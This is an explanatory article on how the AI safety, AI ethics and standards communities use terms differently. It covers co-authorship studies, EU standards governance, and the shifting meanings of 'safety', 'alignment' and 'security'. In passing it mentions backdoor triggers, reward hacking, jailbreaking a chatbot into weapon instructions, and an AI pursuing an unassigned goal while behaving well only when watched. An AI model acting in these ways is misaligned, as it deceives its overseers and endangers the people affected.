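# Terminological fragmentation between the AI safety, AI ethics and standards communities

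## Three communities that use the same words

Terminological fragmentation means that groups working on one subject use the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing. It is common in work on artificial intelligence (AI). For example, an AI safety researcher, an AI ethics researcher and a member of a technical standards committee would all agree that a model that decides which emergency department patients see a doctor first "must be safe", but they would check different things.

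The three would check different things, so the model could satisfy any one of them and fail the other two. The safety researcher would want to know whether the model still ranks patients well when a new disease brings in cases unlike its training data, whether someone could have planted a hidden trigger in it during training, and whether the reasoning it prints is the reasoning that produced the ranking. The ethics researcher would compare its errors across racial groups, find out whether patients had consented to the use of their records, and ask what a patient can do about a wrong ranking, and might also ask whether a hospital should hand the decision to a model at all. The committee member would ask for documents that list the ways the system could hurt someone, how bad and how likely each one is, and what the manufacturer did about it, along with evidence that the manufacturer runs a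 proper quality management system.

### Who they are

The AI safety community works on preventing harm from AI systems, and historically its main worry has been advanced systems that people can no longer control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the community's technical programme to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems: avoiding unwanted side effects, preventing systems from collecting their reward without doing the task (reward hacking), supervising systems too capable for a person to check directly (scalable oversight), learning by trial and error without dangerous trials, and maintaining performance when the data change. Much current work also goes into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour.

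The AI safety community has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, which made it harder for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) to compare safety papers with ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. For safety papers, they had to start with an existing peer-reviewed collection and add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They ended up with 1,780 papers and warn that the set may miss discussion on influential forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Nobody has to approve a preprint or forum post before other researchers start using its vocabulary. Safety researchers answer mainly to the laboratories and universities that employ them, to their funders and to one another. Roytburg and Miller also describe a strong influence from effective altruism, a movement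 that treats reducing the risk of human extinction as a long-term moral priority.

The AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, mostly in systems that are already in use. Roytburg and Miller trace its intellectual roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Some of its concerns hardly appear in safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention software that manages workers, unequal environmental harms, and the gap between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is.

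The AI ethics community's two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. By July 2025 they had published 942 and 833 papers respectively. FAccT met most recently in Montréal in June 2026, and the UT Austin School of Information (2026) describes it as a mix of computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars. FAccT's organisers say its subjects include the distribution of power and welfare, and whether a given decision should be left to a computer system. The community also produces audits of systems and documentation formats such as the model card, a short description of what a model is for and how well it performs. Peer reviewers decide what gets into the proceedings, a form of gatekeeping that AI safety largely lacks. Many researchers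 also want to be accountable to the people a system affects. In the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, participatory methods, in which those people help to design or judge the system, appeared only in the ethics half.

The standards community consists of committees and agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. It belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and it first met in April 2018. Delegates represent countries, and each country has one vote, as the committee's chair, Wael Diab, explains in a presentation. The committee has held plenary meetings about twice a year, and its working groups have conveners from the national standards bodies of Canada, China,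 Ireland, Japan and other countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

Outside organisations can follow SC 42's work as "liaisons". ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD, the Partnership on AI, and other standards committees, including those for railways, nuclear instrumentation and cinematography. SC 42's definitions therefore have to make sense to people who work far from AI research.

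In June 2021 two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI called JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and writes others to support European law, namely the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities take the company to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced such a citation on 19 October 2026 for EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems.

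People disagree about whom JTC 21 answers to. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It wants the public to know which organisations the experts come from. Replying to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission accepted responsibility for requesting the standards, monitoring the work and reviewing the finished texts, but said it has no power over the technical content because standardisation is a private activity that runs on consensus. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that the department concerned held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

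In a letter to the same group, the European Commission (2025) had put the number of registered experts at more than 200 and acknowledged that most participants come from industry, which it considered natural for such technical texts. The dispute was still going in late November 2026, when the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Who drafts the standards matters for vocabulary as well as for democracy, because a definition in a harmonised standard, unlike one in a conference paper, can help decide whether a product complies with the law.

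### Terms and concepts

A term is a word or phrase, and a concept is what the term stands for. If every term stood for exactly one concept, and every concept had exactly one term, members of the three communities could understand each other by learning a list of words. But communities can use one term for different concepts, or different terms for one concept, and these two mismatches have different consequences.

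Sometimes one term covers several concepts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for clearer language using the simple example of "AI security", which to some people means protecting AI systems from cyberattacks and to others means the consequences of advanced AI for national security. Two officials could agree to fund AI security while one is thinking of engineers who patch servers and the other of analysts who study rival states. Their agreement makes sense under either meaning, so neither has a reason to ask what the other meant.

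One concept can also go by several terms. Most ethics researchers would describe a nurse and a model sorting patients together as "human-AI interaction". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers often put the same situation under "multi-agent systems", with the human as one of the agents. This is unlikely to lead anyone to agree to something by mistake, but a person who searches the literature for one term will miss the papers that use the other, and may spend a year developing a method that already exists.

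The kind of mismatch is not always obvious. "Transparency" in AI ethics and "interpretability" in AI safety are probably neighbouring concepts, though they can look like two names for one. Roytburg and Miller pair them, since both respond to the fact that people cannot see how a model reaches its outputs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked more closely at what the papers do, and their findings suggest that the concepts differ. Ethics papers have mostly examined automated decisions that come with no explanation, or with one that the person concerned cannot act on, while safety papers have concentrated on understanding, monitoring and controlling the system's internal workings. A tool that shows an engineer which internal components drive a patient's ranking may be of no use to the patient. A glossary that listed the two terms as synonyms would be wrong, and few readers would notice the error.

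### Labels with disputed borders

The terms "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are also used inconsistently. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts the two labels "for the sake of convenience" and notes that alignment, roughly the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values, sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of either of the others. Roytburg and Miller instead treat safety and ethics as two tracks within alignment research. Depending on the author, alignment can therefore be separate from AI safety, part of it, or the larger field that contains it.

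Governments use "AI safety" even more broadly. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, finds no consistent definition of the term across research and regulation. Its example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used the term for harms ranging from intellectual property violations to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report* includes deliberate misuse under safety, but would prefer to keep "safety" for unintentional failures and "security" for attacks.

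The communities' members also overlap. ACM FAccT's call for papers lists safety alongside fairness and justice as subjects for audits and evaluations. Ethics conferences now publish work on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), which was once a safety topic, and both research communities study how a system might learn what people value. SC 42 has projects on ethical and societal concerns and on the robustness of neural networks, so its members borrow words from both fields. Most collaboration between researchers still stays within safety or within ethics, but some researchers publish in both.

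Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that their two-way division is a simplification, but keep it because it makes the data manageable. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer label for attempts to bring social science into safety research, partly because they could not tell what it means in practice or how it differs from other safety work. The omission is awkward because work under that label is an obvious place to look for contact between the two fields. The names of the three communities are useful for identifying where a vocabulary is mainly used, but much less reliable for sorting individuals.

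### The case for common terms, and the worry about them

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a standard taxonomy (an agreed set of terms and the relations between them) and ranks it ninth among its priorities by cost-effectiveness. It argues that researchers, policymakers, companies and funders would learn faster and coordinate better if they meant the same things by the same words. This is plausible, and a shared taxonomy would certainly have helped the two officials with their budget for AI security.

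But a shared word can also blur a distinction that one community needs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk assessment estimates how severe and how probable that harm is. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model producing biased text that especially harms some groups. The assessment rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", which here means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Someone who uses one word for both concepts can easily report the hazard and believe they have assessed the risk. Khlaaf wants consistent terminology that keeps the distinctions of safety engineering, but other communities might not accept those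 terms.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have a related worry that an effort to bring safety and ethics researchers together could hide a real conflict of values behind a false consensus. Some disputes between the two fields are about facts and others are about values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would like the fields to share a vocabulary for saying which kind of dispute they are having. It is an open question whether a common vocabulary would help these communities coordinate or would erase distinctions they need, and the answer may well differ from word to word.

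## How little the communities work together

People who write a paper together have to agree on what its terms mean, so the amount of joint work is a rough guide to how often the communities notice their differences in terminology. Two studies have measured contact between AI safety and AI ethics, one by counting co-authors and the other by examining what the papers discuss. Both found little contact, although their methods exaggerate the gap somewhat. Neither covered the standards community.

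### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. In a test on 75 papers that belonged to neither field, this filter wrongly passed 41.3% as safety and 56% as ethics, so they used a language model to check from titles and abstracts whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. This second step seems sound, since the model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators on more than 90% of a 120-paper sample.

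Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper. They divided the number of safety keywords a paper matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched, so a score of 1 means "pure safety", 0 means "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way by combining the author's papers, and restricted the network analysis to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

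The study's main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts once in the overall calculation but counts against each group in the separate ones. Out of every 100 links, roughly 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. If two groups of similar size picked co-authors at random, about 50 would cross.

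Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of these chains. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the analysis counts authors, not papers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network have very many co-authors, and it has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

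The divide also looks smaller when measured by the distance between researchers than by homophily. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so by this measure they are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

### What the keyword labels do to the result

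Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the words they use, then found that people who use the same words tend to write together, so they partly assumed the split in vocabulary when they assigned the labels. Some of the sorting is also debatable, since "interpretability", "explainability" and "AI transparency" are on the safety list, while plain "transparency" is on the ethics list. A paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety if it used "explainability" and none of the ethics keywords.

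Another problem is that co-authors' labels come partly from the papers they wrote together. Each joint paper makes its authors more likely to get the same label, so homophily would come out above 50% even if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the link between authors and their papers. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

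Mixed authors make up 51% of the network (2,328 people). The published homophily figures match one another exactly if every author counted is on one of two sides, which suggests that the calculation had no third group for mixed authors. It must still have included them, because homophily among pure authors alone would be 100%. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have shared a paper, since the paper's keywords would count towards both their scores. The calculation probably put each mixed author on the side that their papers leaned towards.

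The 83.1% therefore makes the population look more neatly divided than it is. But one stray ethics keyword in one safety paper is enough to make someone count as a mixed author, so the true share of people who work in both fields is probably well below 51%.

### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoided the keyword problem by sorting papers by source. Of their 3,555 papers, 1,775 came from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 from the safety collection. One drawback is that a paper on jailbreaking counts as ethics if it appeared at FAccT. Their picture of the safety field also differs rather a lot from Roytburg and Miller's, because Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, while many of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety papers were preprints.

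They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields. A paper that never addresses the other field as a field scores 1, a passing mention scores 2, a major thread scores 3, and a paper whose central topic is the other field scores 4. The integration scale measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 1 means that it stays within one field's framing or treats the other field only as an opponent. A paper that merely borrows topics or techniques scores 2, one that argues that the fields' concerns are connected scores 3, and one that builds a joint method or proposal scores 4. Scores below 3 count as low, which gives four modes of engagement:

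| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 (1.7%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 (0.9%) |

A typical disengaged paper is a narrow technical or empirical study that takes its goal as given. In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper puts both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. One such paper describes a public deliberation exercise on how a language model should behave, but says little about safety researchers' main worries. Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. One ethics paper dismisses loss of control as "an extremely premature set of concerns", on the grounds that an AI system has to work before it can work too well. Critical bridging means looking for common ground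 while being explicit about the disagreements. For instance, Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that dividing research into near-term and long-term concerns causes confusion and fuels conflict.

Most of the confrontational papers (26 of 32) come from ethics, while most of the papers that bridge the two fields (38 of 59) come from safety. In safety, 60% of papers never mention the other field, compared with 75% in ethics.

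The 95.4% figure shows that few papers discuss the relationship between the fields or combine their concerns, but the papers it counts may still have something in common with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set a high bar for engagement. They instructed the model not to count using the other field's topics or methods as engagement by itself, so an ethics paper about training language models on human feedback, a standard subject in safety, would score 1 for engagement unless it also discussed the safety field. Most papers in any field are also about their own problem and have no reason to discuss neighbouring fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not score another pair of fields for comparison.

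To check the model's scoring, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is complete agreement), was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not independent evidence that the model was right, because the human raters had by then seen its reasons.

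The finding that most papers are disengaged would hold even if the model had made many classification errors, but the counts for the rare modes are less certain. If just 2% of the papers it classed as disengaged belonged in the rare modes instead, those modes would gain about 67 papers, which is more than the whole bridging group. A check of 100 papers could miss an error rate that small.

### Different words, and different subjects

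Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the vocabulary of titles and abstracts, using a log-odds ratio to measure whether each word was more typical of ethics or safety papers, and by how much. Words about disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse (a person's means of challenging or changing a decision) were almost exclusive to ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risk, software bugs, backdoors and out-of-distribution errors (mistakes on inputs unlike the training data) were almost exclusive to safety papers.

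This method finds words that only one field uses. Such words cause less trouble, because a safety researcher who meets "recourse" for the first time can look it up. Word counts cannot detect a word that both fields use often but in different senses. In their reading, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found one paper that uses "alignment" for whether gradients, the adjustments calculated during training, point the same way, and another that uses it for agreement between a model's decisions and a person's. Those senses are different enough that a reader would soon notice. Closer senses are more likely to cause trouble, and neither study counted them.

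*Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) uses a language model to separate the senses of a word by context, and then identifies the senses that are specific to a discipline. It covers more than 12 million abstracts from 300 fields. A similar analysis of safety and ethics papers would show much more about terminological fragmentation than co-authorship or word frequency can.

About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, which means training a system to predict what people prefer. Each topic accounts for about 10% of disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields connect most directly through value alignment, the question of whose values a system should follow and how it can learn them.

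None of the 59 bridging papers falls into the category "robustness and adversarial resilience", which covers methods for keeping a system reliable on unusual or hostile inputs. If the share were the same as among disengaged papers (20.19%), about 12 of the bridging papers would be in it. None of the confrontational papers is in the category either, so the fields do not seem to argue about robustness.

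But the scoring instructions probably account for part of this result. They use robustness as an example of what does *not* count as integration. Showing that a lack of robustness leads to discrimination "is not enough by itself", and neither is combining a robustness technique with a fairness metric. The annotations include 78 papers on fairness under distribution shift, or whether a system stays fair when its data change. The two fields would seem to overlap in such papers, yet many of them would score low under these rules. It is safer to conclude that papers on robustness rarely discuss the two fields as fields than that the fields share no technical work.

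### The missing third community

No comparable study seems to exist for the standards community. The closest is *Bias baked in* (2025), in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to work out who sits on the European committee, JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The group therefore searched LinkedIn and similar sources, and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% for universities or think tanks, and 9% for civil society organisations.

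The sample is incomplete, since the committee has more than 200 experts. A larger problem is that the figures list only employers, so they don't show which community each person belongs to. The 23 people from universities and think tanks might include several safety researchers, several ethics researchers or none of either, and so might the company employees. Membership may also be a poor guide to who chooses the words. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards.

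### How meanings drift, and what the data cannot show

Groups develop specialised words because these save time among people who already know the subject. Within a group, people tend to notice misunderstandings when a colleague questions a sentence in a draft or builds the wrong thing. If two groups rarely share drafts, each can adjust a word's meaning to suit its own problems without the other being able to object.

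The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to an organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An unnamed expert who sits on both the international committee, SC 42, and the European one, JTC 21, said that nobody in SC 42 challenged its definition of risk until JTC 21 had to write standards to support a law. The definition had caused no trouble while the people using it had similar purposes.

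The amount of jargon that comes with separation varies by field, though. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) uses papers from the digital library JSTOR to compare how far apart fields are in citations with how efficiently they could communicate, judging by the phrases they use. Communication became less efficient as citation distance grew, but the rate depended on the field. The Santa Fe Institute's summary describes ecology as "balkanized by jargon" and the social sciences as relatively integrated. So even a perfect measure of the distance between AI safety and AI ethics would not show how different their vocabularies are.

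A lack of collaboration between the communities would not explain why their terms differ. Separation could have produced the different words, or the different words could keep people apart, since it is easier to write with someone who uses the same terms. Both could be true. *Bridging Cultural Holes in Organizations* (Tasselli, Zappa and Lomi, 2020) treats the vocabularies and communication networks inside an organisation as shaping each other. A third factor could also explain both the separation and the different words. Safety and ethics researchers have different training, funders and values, and might use different words even if they were in regular contact.

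To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see, for example, whether an author's use of "robustness" changes after a first paper with someone from the other field. In their one result that covers several years, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the texts of the two fields have become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be responsible, by making all scientific prose sound alike. In that case, the papers would become more similar without their authors agreeing any more on what the words mean.

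## How "safety", "alignment" and "fairness" acquired several meanings

Several key terms in AI research have changed meaning in the past ten or fifteen years, and not in the same way in every community. Researchers borrowed terms from older fields, broadened them to win allies, narrowed them to what they could measure, and sometimes replaced them. "Safety" has gone through all of these changes.

### What "safety" means to a safety engineer

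Safety was an engineering discipline long before AI researchers borrowed the word. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes this definition and stresses that somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. An engineer who calls a power plant safe means that the risk from that plant, used in a particular way, stays below such a limit.

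AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary but often leave out the limit and the specific use. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. Companies now use the term for general-purpose models, sometimes to support vague claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They suspect it helps companies sell unreliable systems to the military, because the familiar words make the systems seem to meet established standards.

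The criticism of the vocabulary is convincing, but the companies' motive for using it is harder to establish. They may have borrowed the engineers' words simply because they had no better ones, since nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a general-purpose model will cause a catastrophe.

### Doing what the developers intend

Khlaaf thinks AI researchers lost an essential part of the meaning of "safety" when they began to equate it with alignment. In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people it is for. Aligning an AI system means making it do what people intend or value, so Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement. Safety is about the harm a system can do to others, including harm it does while working exactly as intended.

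Khlaaf illustrates this with an automated car. One system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane for its next turn. A matching safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that forces a motorcyclist to brake hard in order to reach its lane does what its passenger wants, but does it unsafely.

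Some people who worry about human extinction agree that good intentions are not enough. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) discusses an argument by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, that AI systems could do enormous damage together even if each serves its owner well. Cars similarly take their drivers where they want to go but pollute the air for everyone.

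Khlaaf argues that somebody has to look for hazards and assess them even when a specification is well intentioned, because it can still have consequences that nobody foresaw. This anticipates an objection alignment researchers could raise, that human values already protect the motorcyclist because nearly everyone wants cars not to hurt people.

A stronger reply is that misalignment itself creates hazards. Khlaaf does not want to count alignment even as a part of safety, but Khlaaf's account of safety covers harm from failed attempts to carry out the developers' intentions. An AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it is a failure of this kind, and testers could miss the failure if the system behaved well whenever they were watching. It therefore seems reasonable to treat alignment as one part, but not the whole, of making advanced systems safe.

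### How "AI safety" became broader

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He believes they wanted to make their subject respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but it also meant that someone could be an AI safety researcher without working on extinction risk. People who did work on extinction risk then popularised the term "existential safety" to counter the dilution.

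Evidence from closer to the time supports most of this history. In a 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, Critch said that people concerned about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism since about 2015 or 2016. Critch had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", which makes sense only if "safety" means preventing extinction. So the term had a broad meaning in public, but some of the people using it had a narrower one in mind. Critch is not an entirely independent source, however, having just written a long report on existential safety with Krueger.

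*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives a more innocent explanation for the broadening. It observes that most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain the work through those problems because they are concrete. It also mentions that science-fiction stories about AI put some academics off the subject, which fits Krueger's later account better. Both explanations could be true. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Krueger gives as an example of the broader usage, is consistent with both. It is about preventing accidents in machine-learning systems, a subject researchers could have chosen either to gain respectability or because accidents are easy to study.

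Critch and Krueger broadened "safety" but left AI ethics outside it. They described fairness, accountability and transparency as "non-safety issues" because many such problems pose no direct physical danger, although they thought these issues could affect humanity's survival if AI became much more powerful. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, has published the opposing complaint that many people in Silicon Valley think of safety as alignment and so overlook the harm that present systems do to society.

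"Existential safety" now has more than one meaning too. Critch prefers to reserve it for preventing human extinction, because people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on which other outcomes would be as bad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers any catastrophe that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Preventing a permanent worldwide dictatorship would probably count under the institute's definition, but not under Critch's.

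### From "safety" to "security"

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by intent, using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. Random noise may corrupt the message on the way, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob checks that it still matches. An attacker could change the message and calculate a new checksum, so to protect against attackers Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

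Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. This test usually gives the same answer as the test of intent, but the two can differ over misuse. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, it is a security failure by the test of intent, because the person acted deliberately. By Khlaaf's test it is at least partly a safety failure, because the people in danger are outside the system.

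In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, but the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and that its priorities would include weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned NIST's US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, though its new name includes neither "safety" nor "security".

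Politics probably had a lot to do with these changes. Krueger, who was a founding research director at the UK institute, writes that the Trump administration and technology companies came to associate "AI safety" with "wokeness", and used this to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment and extinction. The association was easy to make because early work on language model safety had focused heavily on racial and gender bias. Shortly before the UK change, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that building things such as "reliable power plants" would. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

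A test of whether a model will help build a weapon is the same under any of these names. But many people had included bias in "AI safety", and it has no obvious place in "AI security", so the new name made bias easier to leave out.

### "Alignment" and its rivals

People who wanted a more specific word than "safety" often chose "alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a question on the forum LessWrong, favored "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to mean ethical and security concerns. Krueger wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become the more popular term for technical work on extinction risk.

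The term "alignment" had both a narrow and a broad meaning almost from the start. In a companion post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says that people invented it for the hard technical problem of building an AI system whose goals match yours so well that you can delegate to it and trust it not to act against you. A 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, fits that description. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, soon used "AI alignment" for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that the results are good, which could include almost anything.

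Two narrower senses have since become common. Value alignment means that a system acts in accordance with human values. Intent alignment, which the researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2018, means that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. A hospital's booking assistant that sends a patient to the wrong clinic because it misread an address is still intent-aligned, since it was trying to help. An assistant that helps its operator write fraudulent letters is also intent-aligned, but a value-aligned assistant would presumably refuse.

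These two senses still leave open what a system should follow. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that it makes a large difference whether a system follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by their behaviour), ideal preferences, interests or values. For example, someone trying to give up smoking may ask an assistant to order cigarettes. Ordering them would follow the request and fit the person's past purchases, but it would be bad for their health and go against their considered wishes. Since people also disagree about values, Gabriel thought the main task was to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

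The word "alignment" spread to the rest of AI research after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 predicted text and did not reliably follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user might have to type a list of fruits with their French names and let the model continue it. Developers used alignment techniques to make such models follow instructions, and Krueger says that AI researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want. This usage confuses a system's goals with its abilities. A model may give a wrong translation because it has the wrong goal or because it cannot translate the word.

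Definitions of alignment now tend to mention behaviour, goals and values together, but most alignment work is on behaviour, which researchers can observe. One researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

Krueger objects to claims that a model "is aligned", because a developer who says this usually means that the model seems aligned and has no proof that it is. Finding out whether a system can be trusted is a separate problem, which Krueger calls assurance and thinks may be harder than alignment. A customer who hears that a model is aligned may well assume that the developer has solved both problems.

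Some writers want to replace "alignment" as well. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* preferred "alignment" to "safety", but said that its meaning was slipping and that another word would probably be needed soon. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes "aimability" for making a system do what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The distinction is useful, but neither word has become common. If either did, people with other purposes would probably start using it too, as happened with "AI safety" and "alignment".

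### How measurement narrows a word

People's values are hard to observe, so researchers who want a model to respect them need something easier to measure. They can ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on thousands of such choices. "Aligned" then comes to mean, in practice, "gives answers that people rate highly".

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined how often this and other meanings occur. They searched 37,260 abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for papers published from 2022 to August 2025. After filtering by keyword and topic, three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and kept 281 that dealt with the social side of alignment. A topic-modelling program then grouped the papers by the words in their abstracts:

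| What "aligned" means in practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 75 |
| Fitting the values, morals or culture of some group | 66 |
| Showing little bias between groups | 45 |
| Refusing harmful requests, even from users who try to get round the refusal | 32 |
| Suiting an individual user | 25 |
| Behaving well in several languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

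The counts depend on the method. Three of the seven search terms were "feedback", "reinforcement" and "preferences", which are typical of papers about training on people's choices, while "fairness" was not a search term, so the first row's count is probably too high relative to the third's. The annotators also labelled the papers by hand, and safety is much more prominent in their labels than in the program's groups.

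The annotators most often labelled abstracts "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not make clear what the system was supposed to align with. Some of these papers may explain this later in the text. But when Dönmez and Falenska read a selection of papers more closely, they found that even papers about "values" often used the word for whatever the researchers had measured. They recommend that researchers who have measured only preferences not write about "human values" unless they can justify the step from preferences to values.

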